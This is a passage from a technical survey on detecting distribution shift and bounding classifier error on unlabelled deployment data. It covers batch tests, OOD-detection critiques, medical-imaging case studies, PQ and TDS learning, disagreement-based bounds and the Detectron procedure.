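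The classifier two-sample test trains a second model, the domain classifier, to tell source inputs from new ones. The user trains it on half of the data and tests it on the other half, where it should be right about 50 percent of the time if nothing has changed. The split makes the test weak on small batches. With ten source inputs and ten new ones, the classifier has only ten examples to learn from, and it must get at least nine of the other ten right to reach the 5 percent significance level. With 50 of each, it needs to get 32 out of 50 right.

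H-divergence instead compares how hard the samples are to model. Ginsberg and colleagues tested a version that uses three variational autoencoders, networks that compress inputs and then reconstruct them. The user trains one on source data, one on the new batch and one on an equal mixture of the two. The statistic is the loss on the mixture minus the smaller of the other two losses. If the distribution hasn't changed, the three losses are equal on average, but a mixture of two different distributions may be harder to model than either alone.

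Finally, a user can pool an OOD detector's scores, as in the half-point example. Ginsberg and colleagues scored inputs with a variant of the Mahalanobis distance and used a KS test to compare the new batch's scores with those of unseen source inputs.

None of these five tests measures harm. Black-box shift detection at least uses the base model's outputs, which makes it less sensitive to changes that the model ignores. But the model's predictions may still be wrong after such a change.

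### An early comparison on images

Rabanser and colleagues compared many combinations of reduction method and test on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. They altered some or all of the images and gave the detectors between 10 and 10,000 images. Some alterations were adversarial, meaning small changes designed to make a classifier fail. They repeated each experiment on five random splits of the data.

The share of altered images had a large effect. These are the percentages of shifts that black-box shift detection, the best method overall, detected:

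| Share of images affected | 10 images | 50 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 11 | 24 | 54 | 66 |
| 50 percent | 14 | 52 | 72 | 85 |
| 100 percent | 26 | 61 | 84 | 86 |

When only a tenth of the images had changed, even a batch of 1,000 images gave only slightly better than a 50% chance of detection. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection may suit this case better, as it did for the single extreme score above. Outlier detection works only if the affected images look unusual individually. Faint noise in a tenth of the images would be hard to detect with either method.

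The domain classifier did badly on small samples. It detected 1 percent of shifts with ten images, 21 percent with a hundred, and 67 percent with ten thousand. Testing each raw pixel separately detected 3 percent of shifts with ten images and 72 percent with ten thousand. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that separate tests on each dimension did about as well as MMD, despite the heavy Bonferroni correction.

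They also used the domain classifier to check for harm. It ranks the new inputs by how confidently it assigns them to the new sample, and an expert labels those at the top. If the base model is often wrong on these, the user should suspect that the shift is harmful. They report that this method approximated the model's accuracy on the new data well with labels for a hundredth or a thousandth of the images.

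This saving may not carry over to other shifts. Suppose a batch of 1,000 records includes 20 very strange ones, and the model is wrong on ten of them. An expert who labels only those 20 finds an error rate of 50 percent, but the ten errors add only one percentage point to the error rate on the whole batch. Labeling only the strange records can also underestimate the error rate, if the model fails on new inputs that look ordinary. The check is a quick way to find possible failures, but an unbiased estimate of the error rate requires labels for a random sample.

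### Chest X-rays during the pandemic

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) applied batch tests to a real change in the inputs. They used 239,235 chest X-rays from 78,542 patients at a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario, taken between 2016 and 2020. The base model predicted 14 findings, such as pneumonia. One test ran MMD on 512 features from an autoencoder, a second ran it on the model's 14 outputs, and a third combined the two.

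To track the arrival of COVID-19, researchers compared samples of 500 images from periods at least 30 days apart. The combined test signalled a change after the first wave began and again after it ended, both times with some delay. The model's AUROC, averaged over the findings, barely changed.

Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect changes in the data. For a user concerned about harm, it also matters that the test raised an alarm while the model's average performance was stable. However, the shift may not have been harmless, because a program extracted the labels from radiologists' reports and COVID-19 was not among the 14 findings. The AUROC therefore couldn't show whether the model was still adequate for a hospital that needed to recognize the new disease.

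Further experiments compared samples of 4,000 images after replacing part of one sample with images of patients from a single group. The combined test detected the change when 5 percent were replaced with patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients over 65 it took 30 percent. The groups' starting sizes explain part of the difference. Young adults made up only 6 percent of patients, so replacing 5 percent of the sample nearly doubled their share, to about 11 percent. Over-65s were already 62 percent, and replacing 30 percent raised their share to only 73 percent. Starting size can't be the whole explanation, because the tests detected an increase in inpatients, the largest class of patient, more easily than an increase in outpatients, who were much rarer.

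Sample size also mattered. With 4,000 images, the combined test reached significance when images of male patients replaced 40 percent of the batch. With 500 images, the p-value stayed at or above 0.1 at every replacement level tested. A small clinic might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

Kore and colleagues recommend using an alarm to decide when to pay for new labels, and point out that a batch test can also help keep a labelling scheme up to date. Suppose a hospital checks its model each month on 90 men and 10 women, matching its original patient mix, and the model errs on 8 percent of men and 20 percent of women. The check shows an error rate of 9.2 percent. If the patient mix reverses and the hospital keeps sampling as before, the check still shows 9.2 percent, although the true rate is now 18.8 percent. A test on the unlabelled inputs could reveal that the sample no longer represents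 the patients.

### Newer comparisons of the two levels

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tried both approaches on a clearly harmful shift. They trained networks to classify aerial photographs and tested them on photographs of the same kinds of scene from another collection. The accuracy of one network, ResNet-18, fell from 98 to 84 percent.

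Six single-image scores separated the two collections only moderately, with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.77. Thresholds that classified 95 percent of one collection correctly misclassified 83 to 88 percent of the other. Tests on batches of 16, 32 or 64 images generally detected the shift more reliably as the batch grew. The Cramér–von Mises test had consistently high detection rates even with 16 images, while a test based on the Hellinger distance did poorly on small batches. These rates were measured only on shifted batches, so a test that flags too many batches would also score well.

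The gap between the two levels is about what we would expect from pooling weak evidence. If scores were normally distributed with equal spread in both collections, an AUROC of 0.72 would mean that the two average scores differed by about 0.8 standard deviations. A test on the average of 16 scores would then detect the shift about 95 percent of the time.

Single-image scores are faster than batch tests. Most took less than a millisecond per image, and the slowest took about four milliseconds. A batch test must also wait for the batch to fill, a delay that Almansour and Tonguz left out of their timings because it depends on the application. A drone that must avoid an obstacle may not have time to collect even 16 images.

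However, pooling does not always work well. In *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022) tested three networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with shifts that included noise, rotation and adversarial changes. One simple baseline compared the average entropy of the predictions (a measure of uncertainty) between source images and the new batch. With ResNet-50 and batches of 50, its AUROC for telling shifted batches from unshifted ones was 0.74, compared with 0.87 for black-box shift detection.

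Their own method uses the same entropy score but summarizes it differently. It has three steps:

- On source data, find thresholds at which the model would accept about 10, 20, and so on up to 90 percent of inputs as sufficiently certain, and compute a lower bound on each acceptance rate.
- In each new batch, measure the share of inputs that pass each threshold.
- Add up the shortfalls wherever this share is below the bound, and raise an alarm if the total is significantly above zero.

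With batches of 50, this method reached an AUROC above 0.9 on all three networks. The baseline used the same score but did worse because it reduced the batch to one average. In one example, the acceptance rate was normal at the 90 percent threshold but well below the bound at the threshold near 40 percent, so the shift had mainly reduced the number of very confident predictions.

The method is also fast, because it stores only the thresholds and bounds and does not use the source data again. With a million source inputs, a simulated check took less than a thousandth of a second, compared with 95 seconds for black-box shift detection. But it responds only when confidence falls. A shift towards inputs that the model misclassifies very confidently, like the points on the far left of the circle in Podkopaev and Ramdas's example, would raise the acceptance rates and cause no alarm. The bounds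 apply to long-run rates, and the rates in a small batch will often fall below them by chance. A user should therefore check the false-alarm rate on unshifted batches of the same size.

### Objections to OOD detection

Some critics doubt that OOD detection is the right tool even for decisions about single inputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor should reject inputs the model gets wrong, whether or not they resemble the training data. They call this out-of-model-scope detection, where a model's scope is the set of inputs it classifies correctly. The inputs outside the scope make up the mistake region.

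A network classified 93.7 percent of the original CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, 80.4 percent at the first level of brightening and 37.9 percent at the strongest. Suppose that a system receives 1,000 original images and 1,000 at the first level, and that a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector rejects only the brightened ones. The detector would prevent 196 errors but also discard 804 correct predictions, and it would not prevent the 63 errors on the original images.

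Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector of this kind in 54 scenarios, combining 27 datasets with two networks. The detector did best when the unusual images belonged to classes the model had never learned, since every prediction on them is wrong. Even then, it missed more than 7 percent of the model's errors in the median case, because the model also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed more under covariate shift and adversarial changes. They also compared six real detectors and found that those best at recognizing unfamiliar data were not always the best at catching errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) adopts the distinction and treats OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for finding errors.

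Li and colleagues object that the usual scores do not even measure whether an input comes from another distribution. Softmax confidence measures how sure the model is about which known class to choose. It can be low for a photograph of two familiar objects and high for a kind of object that was not in the training data. In tests with 14 ImageNet models, a threshold that accepted 95 percent of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60 percent of the unfamiliar ones.

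Distance scores fail when the network has not learned the features that distinguish new inputs from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so the features of the two overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537.

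Density under a model of the source data is an incomplete score for detecting foreign inputs because it ignores how foreign data are distributed. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is foreign depends on the ratio p(x | foreign)/p(x), and a generative model of source data estimates only the denominator. Li and colleagues give an example in which source data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and foreign data follow one with mean 2. A normal model fits the source data best when centred at 0. Its density then falls on both sides of 0, so the detector flags source inputs on the far left as well as foreign inputs on the right. Moving the centre far to the left makes the fit very poor but improves detection, because density then falls steadily towards the right, where the foreign data are.

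Common remedies have drawbacks. One remedy is to train the classifier to be uncertain on a collection of outliers. Li and colleagues found that this improved the detection of most unfamiliar classes they tried but lowered accuracy by more than 10 percent on familiar classes under covariate shift. They advise users to decide first whether they want a model to handle a change or to flag it. For example, a hospital would usually prefer a model that reads images from a new scanner correctly to one that rejects them all.

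These criticisms apply only partly to batch tests, because a batch can reveal a difference too weak to detect in a single input. If the scores for dog images were normally distributed with the same spread as those for familiar images, an AUROC of 0.537 would correspond to a difference of 0.13 standard deviations. A test on the average score of 50 dog images would detect this difference 24 percent of the time, and it would take about 630 images to reach 95 percent power. But if the features had exactly the same distribution for both groups, no number of dog images would be enough for any test based on those features.

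Guérin and colleagues' objection also applies, because a batch test for P = Q can detect a shift when accuracy has not dropped, as it did on the turntable photographs. But they mention a definition of "out of distribution" (OOD) that avoids the term's ambiguity. A set of images is OOD if the model's accuracy on it falls below a limit the user chooses. This definition does not apply to single images, so testing for it requires a batch. It is close to the fixed-limit criterion of harm.

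### Using both levels

Bar-Shalom and colleagues regard the two kinds of detection as complementary, and a hospital has good reason to use both. A single-input detector can immediately flag a patient with an impossible blood pressure for referral to a doctor, while a batch test can reveal a gradual change in the patients that no single record would show. The single-input detector's threshold should depend on how well its score predicts the model's errors on labelled data, as Guérin and colleagues recommend, and on how many referrals the doctors can handle. At 100 admissions a day, the half-point shift described above would raise referrals from about five to 13 a day.

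Abstention can cause a batch test to miss a shift. Suppose a faulty scanner ruins one image in ten and the detector rejects all the ruined images. A batch test on the accepted images would find nothing wrong, although the detector is now referring far more cases than before. To notice the change, the hospital should test all incoming images or at least track the abstention rate. To judge whether the remaining predictions are reliable, it should examine the accepted images separately and compare them with the source images that the same detector would have accepted. Otherwise, the detector's selection could look like a shift.

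## What unlabelled inputs can and cannot prove

A batch test can show that the inputs have changed, but a hospital wants to know how many predictions are now wrong. Nobody can work out that number without either labels from deployment or an assumption about how the new labels relate to the old ones.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

Suppose 30 percent of the second hospital's patients are over 90, while the first hospital had no patients that old. The model predicts that all of them will survive the next two weeks, and it errs on 5 percent of the other patients. If everyone over 90 survives, the overall error rate is 3.5 percent, and if they all die, it is 33.5 percent. The labelled source data and the new inputs are identical in both cases, so any monitor gives the same estimate in both and is off by at least 15 points in one of them. More data of the same kind would not reduce this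 error. Both cases also satisfy the covariate-shift assumption, because the first hospital has no outcomes for patients over 90 that could contradict either one.

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general condition for determining accuracy from unlabelled inputs. Suppose the user knows the source distribution perfectly, labels included, and also knows the distribution of the new inputs. The user can then determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if the assumptions about the shift leave just one possible probability for each label given each new input. If only one set of label probabilities is possible, the user can calculate the accuracy from it. Now suppose two sets both fit everything the user knows. With two classes, consider a classifier that predicts, wherever the two sets differ,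 the label that is less likely under the first set than under the second. It makes more mistakes if the first set is correct, and the user cannot tell which set is correct.

The problem can arise even when every new input is familiar. Suppose 20 percent of a clinic's patients have pneumonia, and 90 percent of those patients and 10 percent of the others cough. A model that predicts pneumonia for everyone who coughs has an error rate of 10 percent. Later, the share of patients who cough rises from 26 to 50 percent. If an outbreak caused the rise (a label shift), half the patients now have pneumonia and the error rate is still 10 percent. If the clinic has begun to invite people with coughs (a covariate shift), 31 percent of those who cough don't have pneumonia, and the error rate is about 17 percent.

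Garg and colleagues give a similar example with normal distributions, but a sign error in their proof leads them to state wrongly that the two error rates differ for every classifier. If half of the clinic's original patients had pneumonia, for instance, the error rate would be 10 percent under either kind of shift. The impossibility result still holds, because it needs only one classifier for which the rates differ. Ginsberg and colleagues write that covariate shift is the only kind that users can identify without labels. The clinic can identify a change in how many patients cough, but it has to assume that the change is a covariate shift.

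### Estimates under covariate shift

The covariate-shift assumption is enough to determine the error rate if every kind of input in deployment also had some probability at the source. The user can then estimate the ratio Q(x)/P(x) without new labels and use it to reweight the labelled source data, as in the formula for the mistake region.

In practice the weights can be hard to estimate, and a few of them can dominate the result. Suppose dialysis patients make up 0.1 percent of source inputs and 20 percent of new ones, so each has a weight of 200. A validation set of 1,000 source patients would contain about one of them. The estimated error rate would differ by 20 percentage points depending on whether the model was right about that one patient.

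Other estimators rely on assumptions that are harder to state. Average Thresholded Confidence, proposed by Garg and colleagues, sets a confidence threshold using the model's error rate on source data. If that rate is 5 percent, the threshold is the confidence level that 5 percent of source inputs fall below. The share of new inputs below the same threshold is the estimated error rate in deployment. The estimates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average on a later re-creation of the ImageNet photographs, but by 7 to 18 points on four datasets with new varieties of familiar classes. The method fails when the model assigns high confidence to its new mistakes, as in Podkopaev and Ramdas's circle example.

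### Bounds from divergence and joint error

From 2006, Shai Ben-David and colleagues developed upper bounds on the error rate in deployment that separate what the user can measure from what the user must assume. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gives a standard modern form:

risk on Q ≤ risk on P + disc + λ.

The discrepancy, disc, is the most by which any model in the class F disagrees with *f* more often on Q than on P. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, the smallest sum of errors on P and Q that a single model in F achieves.

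To prove the bound, let *h* be the model with the lowest joint error. Wherever *f* is wrong on Q, either *h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so the error rate of *f* on Q is at most that of *h* plus their disagreement on Q. That disagreement is at most their disagreement on P plus disc. They can disagree on P only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement on P is at most the sum of their error rates there. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

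The user can estimate disc from unlabelled inputs, at least in principle, but cannot generally estimate λ without labels from Q. If F contains a model that predicts death for every patient over 90 and agrees with *f* on everyone younger, disc is at least 30 points and the bound is at least 35 percent in both worlds. If F contains no model that predicts death for the patients over 90, disc may be close to zero, but λ is at least 30 points in the world where they die. The user cannot detect this from unlabelled inputs.

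An older version of the bound uses the HΔH-divergence in place of disc. This divergence considers disagreement between every pair of models in the class instead of disagreement with *f*. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, point out that such bounds are usually vacuous, meaning they allow an error rate of 100 percent. The divergence reaches its maximum whenever some pair of models disagrees on all the new inputs and none of the old ones, even if *f* is right about every input.

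Stavropoulos improves the bound in another way. The new quantity, shift multiaccuracy error, is the largest value, over all models h in F, of

(disagreement between *f* and h on Q) − (error of h on P).

The risk on Q is at most this quantity plus λ. The user can compute the quantity without labels from Q, and a developer can train a model to keep it low. Suppose nothing has changed and the best model in the class errs on 5 percent of inputs, so that λ is 10 percent. The older approach then guarantees an error rate of at most about 15 percent, and the new one, which still includes λ, at most about 10 percent.

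### Rejecting individual inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, get around the problem of the patients over 90 by letting the classifier abstain. In their framework, PQ learning, the learner receives labelled inputs from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. It produces a classifier and a set of inputs on which to use it. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must achieve

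(share of P rejected) + (share of Q accepted but misclassified) ≤ ε.

The formula limits rejections on P because no useful limit on rejections on Q is possible in general. If Q looks nothing like P, the right decision may be to reject all of it. The share of Q rejected exceeds the share of P rejected by at most the total variation distance between P and Q.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

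1. Train *f* on the labelled source data.
2. Search the class for a model that agrees with *f* on the source data and contradicts it on as many of the remaining new inputs as possible.
3. If that model contradicts *f* on more than a share ε of the new inputs, reject every input on which the two disagree and go back to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

Step 2 penalises a single disagreement with *f* on the source data more than it rewards contradicting *f* on every new input. The algorithm stops after at most 1/ε rounds of rejection. If the model class is rich enough, the algorithm finds a model that predicts death for everyone over 90, so it rejects those patients in both worlds.

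Rejectron should be accurate because the true labelling rule is a candidate in step 2. The rule agrees with *f* on all the source examples, since *f* makes no mistakes on them. If *f* were still wrong on more than a share ε of the new inputs, the search would find the true rule, or a model that disagrees with *f* even more often, and would continue. Rejectron also never rejects a source example, so with enough examples it will seldom reject other inputs from P.

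This argument holds only if the labelling rule is unchanged and belongs to a known class, the model makes no training errors, and the search for the best model is exact. Klivans, Patel and colleagues note in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) that an exact search is NP-hard even for very simple classes, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. If the labelling rule lies outside the class and the best model in the class errs on 1 percent of each distribution, no algorithm can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections much below √0.01, or 10 percent.

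The guarantee also needs a lot of data. Let d be the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of points that its models can label in every possible way. With n labelled source inputs and n new ones, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron rejects at most ε* of P and misclassifies at most 2ε* of Q, where

ε* = √(8d · ln(2n)/n) + 8 · ln(16/δ)/n.

For linear classifiers on 91 features, the number the Toronto mortality model used, d is 92. Suppose each sample has 143,049 patients, the size of the whole Toronto dataset, and δ is 5 percent. Then ε* is about 25 percent, and the theorem allows errors on 51 percent of the new inputs, which is no better than tossing a coin. Real performance may be much better than this worst case. But Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for some classes, the number of source examples must grow in proportion to d/ε²,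 compared with roughly d/ε when nothing shifts. If an adversary can choose the new inputs, their number must also grow in proportion to d/ε².

Abstaining can also be unfair. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against PQ learning when the training data underrepresent some group, because most of the rejected inputs may come from that group. They recommend collecting more diverse data, or in some cases not using machine learning at all.

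### Accepting or rejecting a whole distribution

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, let the learner reject the new distribution as a whole. They wanted to avoid computing the discrepancy, because all known algorithms for it take exponential time even for linear classifiers. A learner in their framework, TDS learning, must meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

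- Soundness: if the learner accepts, the classifier it produces has an error rate of at most ε on Q.
- Completeness: if the inputs have the same distribution in P and Q, the learner accepts.

Acceptance therefore certifies a low error rate. Rejection doesn't prove harm, because completeness doesn't require a learner to accept benign shifts. The learner may reject any change in the inputs and still meet both conditions.

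One of their algorithms shows how this happens. It compares the moments of the two samples, which are averages such as the mean age or the mean of age times blood pressure, up to some degree k. It rejects if any moment differs too much. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the labelled source data and classifies by its sign. The method works for labelling rules that low-degree polynomials approximate closely from above and below. The squared difference between two such polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on the moments. If the moments match, two polynomials that are close on P must also be close on Q. But the second hospital's older patients would change the mean age, and the algorithm would reject them even if the classifier were equally accurate at every age. The method also requires a lot of computation, because 91 features have about 3.2 million moments of degree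 four or lower.

Another of their algorithms, for linear rules whose boundary passes through the origin, can accept a large shift if the new inputs stay away from that boundary. It uses the source data to locate the boundary to within a small margin, then checks that few new inputs fall where the remaining uncertainty could change the label.

These algorithms assume nothing about the inputs in Q, but they assume that source inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a normal one, and that the true rule belongs to the class. If the rule is outside the class, the guaranteed error rate includes a multiple of λ, and Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this.

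*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to neural networks that predict numbers instead of classes. If the learner accepts, its root-mean-square error on Q is at most the best error that any network in the class achieves on P, plus λ, plus ε. The method builds a set of features from both samples and compares the average products of those features, which avoids listing every moment. It requires extreme values to be rare enough in the source inputs, and some limit on how large the labels can get in deployment. The running time grows polynomially for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units and bounded inputs, but it can grow exponentially as ε shrinks for more general networks.

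A TDS learner certifies only the model it trains, but a hospital can use that model to bound the error of the one it already uses. If the certified model errs on at most 5 percent of new inputs and the hospital's model disagrees with it on 3 percent, the hospital's model errs on at most 8 percent.

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove that PQ learning and TDS learning are equally hard without assumptions about the source inputs. If a TDS learner rejects a distribution, it must have found some difference between the source and new samples, and the proof uses that difference to build a weak test for single inputs. Repeating this divides the inputs into regions. The PQ learner rejects the regions that contain almost only new inputs and uses the TDS learner's classifiers in the rest. So even linear classifiers probably have no efficient TDS learner without assumptions about the source inputs.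 Klivans and colleagues avoid this obstacle for linear classifiers by letting the learner query the labels of inputs it chooses before it sees the new inputs.

### Replacing the true labels with a critic

Rosenfeld and Garg give a bound that works with ordinary deep networks. The rise in error of *f* is the rise in its disagreement with the true labelling rule, g. Since g is unknown on Q, they train a critic, h, to agree with *f* on source inputs and disagree with it on new ones. They then assume that

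Q(f ≠ g) − P(f ≠ g) ≤ Q(f ≠ h) − P(f ≠ h),

where Q(f ≠ h) is the share of Q on which *f* and h disagree. With n source inputs and m new ones, the error rate on Q is then at most

source error + measured rise in disagreement + √((n + 4m) · ln(1/δ)/(2nm)),

with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose *f* errs on 5 percent of 10,000 source inputs, and the critic disagrees with it on 4 percent of source inputs and 19 percent of new ones. With δ at 1 percent and 5,000 new inputs, the bound is about 24 percent. With only 50 new inputs, it is about 42 percent, because the last term alone is 22 points.

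The assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error, so the user can't verify it without labels. Rosenfeld and Garg use simple critics, which are linear functions of the network's features or outputs. They defend the assumption by arguing that if every reasonably simple rule that fits the source labels implies a low error rate on Q, then a low error rate is more likely than a very complicated true rule.

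The critic doesn't have to be accurate, which helps in the circle example. There, *f* mislabels about two thirds of the outer points in deployment, which is about 33 percent of all deployment points, and no straight line that fits the source data reveals this. But a critic that labels every point "outer" disagrees with *f* on about 50 percent of source points and 83 percent of deployment points. The difference of 33 percentage points equals the true rise in error, so the assumption holds.

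In tests on 11 image datasets, the bound held for 98.9 percent of shifts when the critics used the network's outputs, and for all shifts when they used its full set of features. But it was loose, with an average gap from the true error rate of 15 points using outputs and 28 using features. Average Thresholded Confidence was off by only 7 points on average, but it underestimated the error for 70 percent of shifts. It is therefore the better choice for a best guess, while the bound is better when underestimating the error would be dangerous.

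These figures exclude networks trained with domain-adversarial methods, for which the output-based bound held only 75 percent of the time. Such methods penalize a network if a classifier can tell its features for source inputs from those for new inputs. A critic whose disagreement rises by 30 points would yield a classifier that tells them apart with 65 percent accuracy. The training therefore suppresses the critic's disagreement, whether or not *f* is accurate on the new inputs.

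The bound can also be too low because the search for a critic doesn't find the best one. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* describes a training loss that produced a larger rise in disagreement in almost 80 percent of the scenarios tested.

### The assumptions behind D3M

D3M, the monitoring algorithm of Nguyen and colleagues, looks for a rise in good models' largest disagreement with *f*. Their theorems assume that

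- there are two classes, and the same rule gives the true labels in P and Q,
- this rule belongs to the model class, which has a finite VC dimension d,
- the inputs in each batch are independent draws from one distribution, and
- the algorithm can search through every model whose source error is low enough.

The algorithm they run in practice samples models instead of searching through all of them, so the theorems do not strictly cover it.

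If no good model disagrees with *f* more often on Q than on P, the false-alarm rate is at most the chosen level α plus a term of order exp(−nε₀² + d), where n is the number of source examples and ε₀ is a safety margin on the source error. This bound holds for any batch size, but the extra term is small only if nε₀² is well above d. Ignoring constants, a linear model on 91 features with a margin of one percentage point would need more than 920,000 source examples.

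The guarantee of power applies when the largest possible disagreement is higher on Q than on P. It requires a batch size proportional to 1/(ξ − 2ε_f)², where ξ is the largest rise in disagreement that any good model shows and ε_f is the source error of *f*. If ξ is 20 percentage points, reducing the source error from 5 to 2.5 percent reduces the required batch size by more than half. If ξ is less than twice the source error, the formula gives no usable batch size.

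D3M can miss a real rise in error even when its assumptions hold. Suppose *f* errs on 5 percent of source inputs, and the class contains only *f*, the true rule and a third model. The third model is right wherever *f* is wrong but errs on a different 5 percent of source inputs, so it disagrees with *f* on 10 percent. In deployment, the inputs that the third model gets wrong disappear, and *f*'s error rate rises to 9 percent. Both other models now disagree with *f* on 9 percent of inputs. The maximum disagreement with *f* has fallen from 10 to 9 percent, which gives no grounds for an alarm. Nguyen and colleagues prove that D3M's power in such cases is only of the order of α.

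The methods differ in what the user has to take on trust:

| Method | Main assumption | Guarantee | What a user can check without new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Covariate shift, with no new kinds of input | Estimate of the error rate on Q | Whether source data cover the new inputs |
| Divergence bound | Some model in the class does well on both P and Q | Upper limit on the error rate | Source error and, for some classes, the discrepancy |
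| PQ learning | Unchanged rule within the class; exact search | Few errors on accepted inputs and few rejections on P | Rejection rates on P and Q |
| TDS learning | Rule in or near the class; convenient source inputs | Low error if the learner accepts | Some properties of the source inputs |
| Critic bound | Critic's disagreement rises at least as much as the error | Upper limit on the error rate | Whether training was domain-adversarial |
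| D3M | Unchanged rule within the class; exact search | Few false alarms; high power if maximum disagreement rises enough | False-alarm rate on source batches |

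## Running a disagreement test on unlabelled inputs

In PQ learning, the Rejectron algorithm searches for a model that agrees with *f* on the source data and disagrees with it on new inputs. The same search can serve as a statistical test. If the search finds disagreement on a larger share of a new batch than of a batch of ordinary source inputs, the new batch probably differs from the source data.

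Ginsberg and colleagues based the Detectron on this comparison. They could not use Rejectron unmodified because it handles only two classes, needs a dataset that grows with the square of the source sample's size, and has no safeguard against overfitting.

### The procedure

The user needs the base model, the labelled source data and a batch of unlabelled inputs, say 50 new patients. The test has six steps:

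1. Split the source data into a training set, a validation set and a reserve that plays no part in training *f*.
2. Copy *f* and continue training the copy, *g*, to predict the labels in the training set correctly while contradicting *f* on the batch.
3. Remove every input on which *g* contradicts *f*. Train another copy of *f* against the remaining inputs, and repeat until no inputs are left or there are five models.
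4. Record the disagreement rate, which is the share of the batch removed.
5. Draw a random batch of the same size from the reserve and put it through steps 2 to 4 with identical settings. Do this 100 times, with a new random batch each time.
6. Raise an alarm if the new batch's disagreement rate exceeds the 95th percentile of the 100 rates from step 5.

Each *g* is a constrained disagreement classifier. It belongs to the same model class as *f*, is trained with the same algorithm and performs about as well on unseen source data. Within those limits, it disagrees with *f* on as much of the batch as possible. The 100 repetitions are the calibration rounds.

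Suppose the five models remove 14, 7, 3, 1 and 0 of the 50 patients, for a total of 25 and a disagreement rate of 50 percent. If 95 of the calibration rounds removed 22 patients or fewer, the test signals a shift. With only 100 rounds, the threshold is uncertain, so the true false-alarm rate on unshifted batches could easily be 3 or 8 percent instead of 5.

The disagreement rate does not estimate the error rate. Ginsberg (2023), in *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models*, plots the calibration rounds for CIFAR-10 with batches of 50. The models disagreed with *f* on roughly 12 to 26 images per batch, although *f* misclassifies only about one image in eight. A user therefore cannot interpret a disagreement rate of 40 percent without comparing it with the calibration rounds.

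### A loss that rewards contradiction

With two classes, the user can train *g* to contradict *f* by flipping *f*'s predictions on the batch and using them as labels. If there are more classes, *g* can contradict *f* by predicting any of the others. Training *g* to maximize the usual cross-entropy loss on *f*'s predictions is unstable, because the loss grows without limit as the probability *g* gives to *f*'s class approaches zero.

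Ginsberg and colleagues use what they call the disagreement cross-entropy:

ℓ_dis = −(1/(N − 1)) · Σ ln g_c(x), summed over every class c except *f*'s prediction.

Here N is the number of classes and g_c(x) is the probability that *g* gives to class c. The loss is lowest when *g* gives zero probability to *f*'s class and equal probability to each of the others. With ten classes, each of the other nine then gets 1/9, and the loss is ln 9, or about 2.20.

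Some models, such as random forests, do not learn by gradient descent on a loss. For these, the user enters each batch input N − 1 times, once with each label except *f*'s prediction, and gives each copy a weight of 1/(N − 1). For a model that learns from cross-entropy, this gives exactly the same loss.

The full objective adds the ordinary cross-entropy loss, ℓ, on the source data:

Σ_source ℓ(g(x), y) + λ · Σ_batch ℓ_dis(g(x), f(x)).

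The first sum uses the true labels, y, so *g* is free to correct *f*'s mistakes on the source data. The weight λ sets how much contradiction counts. Rejectron makes the source data more important by repeating the whole source dataset as many times as it has examples, which turns 10,000 examples into 100 million. The Detectron instead uses a small weight,

λ = 1/(m + 1),

where m is the batch size.

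A counting argument supports this choice. Suppose *g* receives a reward of 1 for each source example it classifies correctly and λ for each batch input on which it contradicts *f*. For a batch of 50, λ is 1/51, so contradicting *f* on the entire batch adds only 50/51, or about 0.98. Misclassifying even one source example in order to contradict *f* therefore never increases the total reward. Ginsberg and colleagues report that the weight λ needed no tuning.

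However, training minimizes logarithmic losses, which do not behave like counts. Suppose there are two classes and *g* initially gives *f*'s class a probability of 0.99 on every batch input. Lowering this to 0.49 reduces the disagreement loss by 3.9 per input, which comes to 3.85 for a whole batch of 50 after weighting. Halving the probability of a source example's true class, from 0.9 to 0.45, adds only 0.69 to the loss. The objective would therefore improve even if *g* had to misclassify five source examples to contradict the whole batch. The weight discourages such trade-offs but does not rule them out, so the user also has to check *g* on the validation set.

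The weight λ also depends on how the user feeds in the data. Networks learn in steps of a few hundred examples each. When the batch of new inputs is very small, Ginsberg and colleagues include all of it in every step, so each new input counts many times in one pass through the source data. They then divide λ by the number of steps in a pass.

### Stopping before the models memorize the batch

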